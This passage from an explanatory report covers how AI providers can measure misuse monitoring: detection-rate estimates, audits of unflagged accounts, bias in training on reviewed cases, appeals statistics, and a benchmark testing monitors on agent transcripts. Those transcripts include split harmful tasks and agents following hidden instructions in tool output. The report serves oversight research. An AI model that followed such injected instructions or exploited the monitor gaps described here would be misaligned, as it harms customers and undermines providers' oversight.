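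A few dozen planted accounts give only a rough estimate of the system's detection rate. If the system catches 27 of 30, the true rate could be from about 73% to 98%. The result also applies only to the strategies the testers tried, so the provider should report it separately for fast and slow misuse.

The most useful result is the number of harmful answers a user gets before losing access. In the running example, that is about 11 if the provider blocks every flagged request, plus any the user gets while the case waits for a reviewer. The average must include accounts that the system never catches. If 90 test accounts each get 11 harmful answers before a ban and another ten each get 500 without being caught, the average is about 60 across all the accounts, but only 11 if the provider leaves out the ten it missed.

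An overall false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates in some groups, so the provider should publish, or at least track, separate rates for security workers, biologists, heavy users and speakers of different languages.

### Auditing accounts without alarms

Planted accounts can't show how much real misuse the system misses. To estimate that, the provider has to examine a random sample of accounts that never set off an alarm.

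If a share x of these accounts is misusing the service, the chance that n random audits find no misuse is (1 − x)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nx). This chance falls to 5% when nx is about 3, so if the provider audits n accounts and finds no misuse, it can say with 95% confidence that x is below about 3/n.

With 3,000 audits and no misuse found, the limit is one account in 1,000. Among 100 million accounts, that would allow up to 100,000 undetected misusers. If the system misses 1,000 misusers, the provider would have to audit about 100,000 accounts, on average, to find one. The limit assumes that auditors recognize all misuse. If they recognize only half, it doubles to 6/n, where n is the number of audits.

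Sampling suspicious accounts more heavily makes better use of the auditors' time. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and a million of them have totals just below the threshold. It audits 10,000 of that million at random and finds five misusers. Each audited account represents 100 accounts, so the estimate for the group is 500 misusers. The provider must still audit some of the other 99 million. If it audits 10,000 of those at random and finds none, there could still be nearly 30,000 misusers among them. Most of the uncertainty is about the accounts that look innocent, which would include any misusers with unremarkable scores.

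Auditors also need to read enough requests from each account. Redwood Research suggests sampling at least a few queries from every user. If 5% of an account's requests are misuse, three random requests have only a 14% chance of including any, so a small sample is better at deterring misuse than at measuring it. Reading more would give a better estimate but would further reduce the privacy of customers nobody suspects.

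### What reviewed accounts and appeals leave out

Random audits also matter for training. A provider that learns only from accounts reviewed after an alarm learns mainly about the misuse it already detects. Suppose 1,000 accounts use one jailbreak method and 1,000 use another, and the system raises alarms on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among the reviewed misusers, 900 used the first method and 100 used the second. A classifier trained on those cases would treat the second method as rare. If the provider also labeled all unreviewed accounts benign, 900 accounts that used the second method would be mislabeled, and retraining could make the classifier worse at detecting it.

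The audited accounts help correct this if the provider weights each one by the number of accounts it represents. Otherwise, the provider might see a rising share of confirmed alarms and conclude that the system was improving, when it was only getting better at finding one familiar kind of misuse.

Appeals have a similar problem, because many people with a good case never appeal. The table shows what happens to a hypothetical group of 10,000 bans, of which 1,000 are mistakes.

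| | Benign accounts | Misusing accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Reversals | 120 | 9 | 129 |

The provider reverses 1.3% of its bans, but the true error rate is 10%. Reversals miss innocent customers who open a new account or switch to another company instead of appealing, and those who can't prove they had a legitimate purpose. The share of appeals that succeed, about 20%, overstates the error rate. Customers who don't know they are being monitored more closely or quietly restricted can't appeal at all.

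The provider can estimate the error rate directly by asking new reviewers to judge a random sample of banned accounts, mixed with accounts that other reviewers cleared, without telling them the original decisions. A sample of 400 bans would measure a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points. The new reviewers may share the original reviewers' misconceptions, so in some cases the provider should also ask the customer for an explanation.

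### What the unified misuse benchmark measures

A public benchmark would let outsiders compare monitoring systems without access to customers' accounts. The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 is a step toward this, but it tests monitors on one agent transcript at a time. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include the split tasks described earlier and cases in which the agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

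With false positives limited to 10%, the best monitor in the main comparison caught 93% of harmful split tasks. Only about half of its first flags came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, and most of the others came before that step. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

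Monitors that examined the agent's actions detected hidden-instruction attacks far better than monitors that looked for harmful intent in the conversation. But when an agent follows someone else's hidden instructions, the customer is a victim, so the provider should stop the agent without counting the flag against the customer's account.

Refusals raise the opposite problem. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses, and counted a flag as a false positive if the agent refused at its first chance to do harm. Most of the models they tested as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. Such flags are unnecessary for deciding whether to interrupt an agent, but they matter for judging the account, because a refused request for help with a crime is still evidence about the person who sent it.

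The benchmark does not cover account histories, ordinary jailbreaks, or users who try to evade the monitor. Because a language model simulated the agents and their tools, the benign transcripts can't show how often real customers would trigger flags. The 10% limit on false positives would also be far too loose for customers with many sessions. A benchmark for account monitoring would need long histories with realistic gaps between sessions, customers whose honest work resembles misuse, and attackers who adapt after each refusal.
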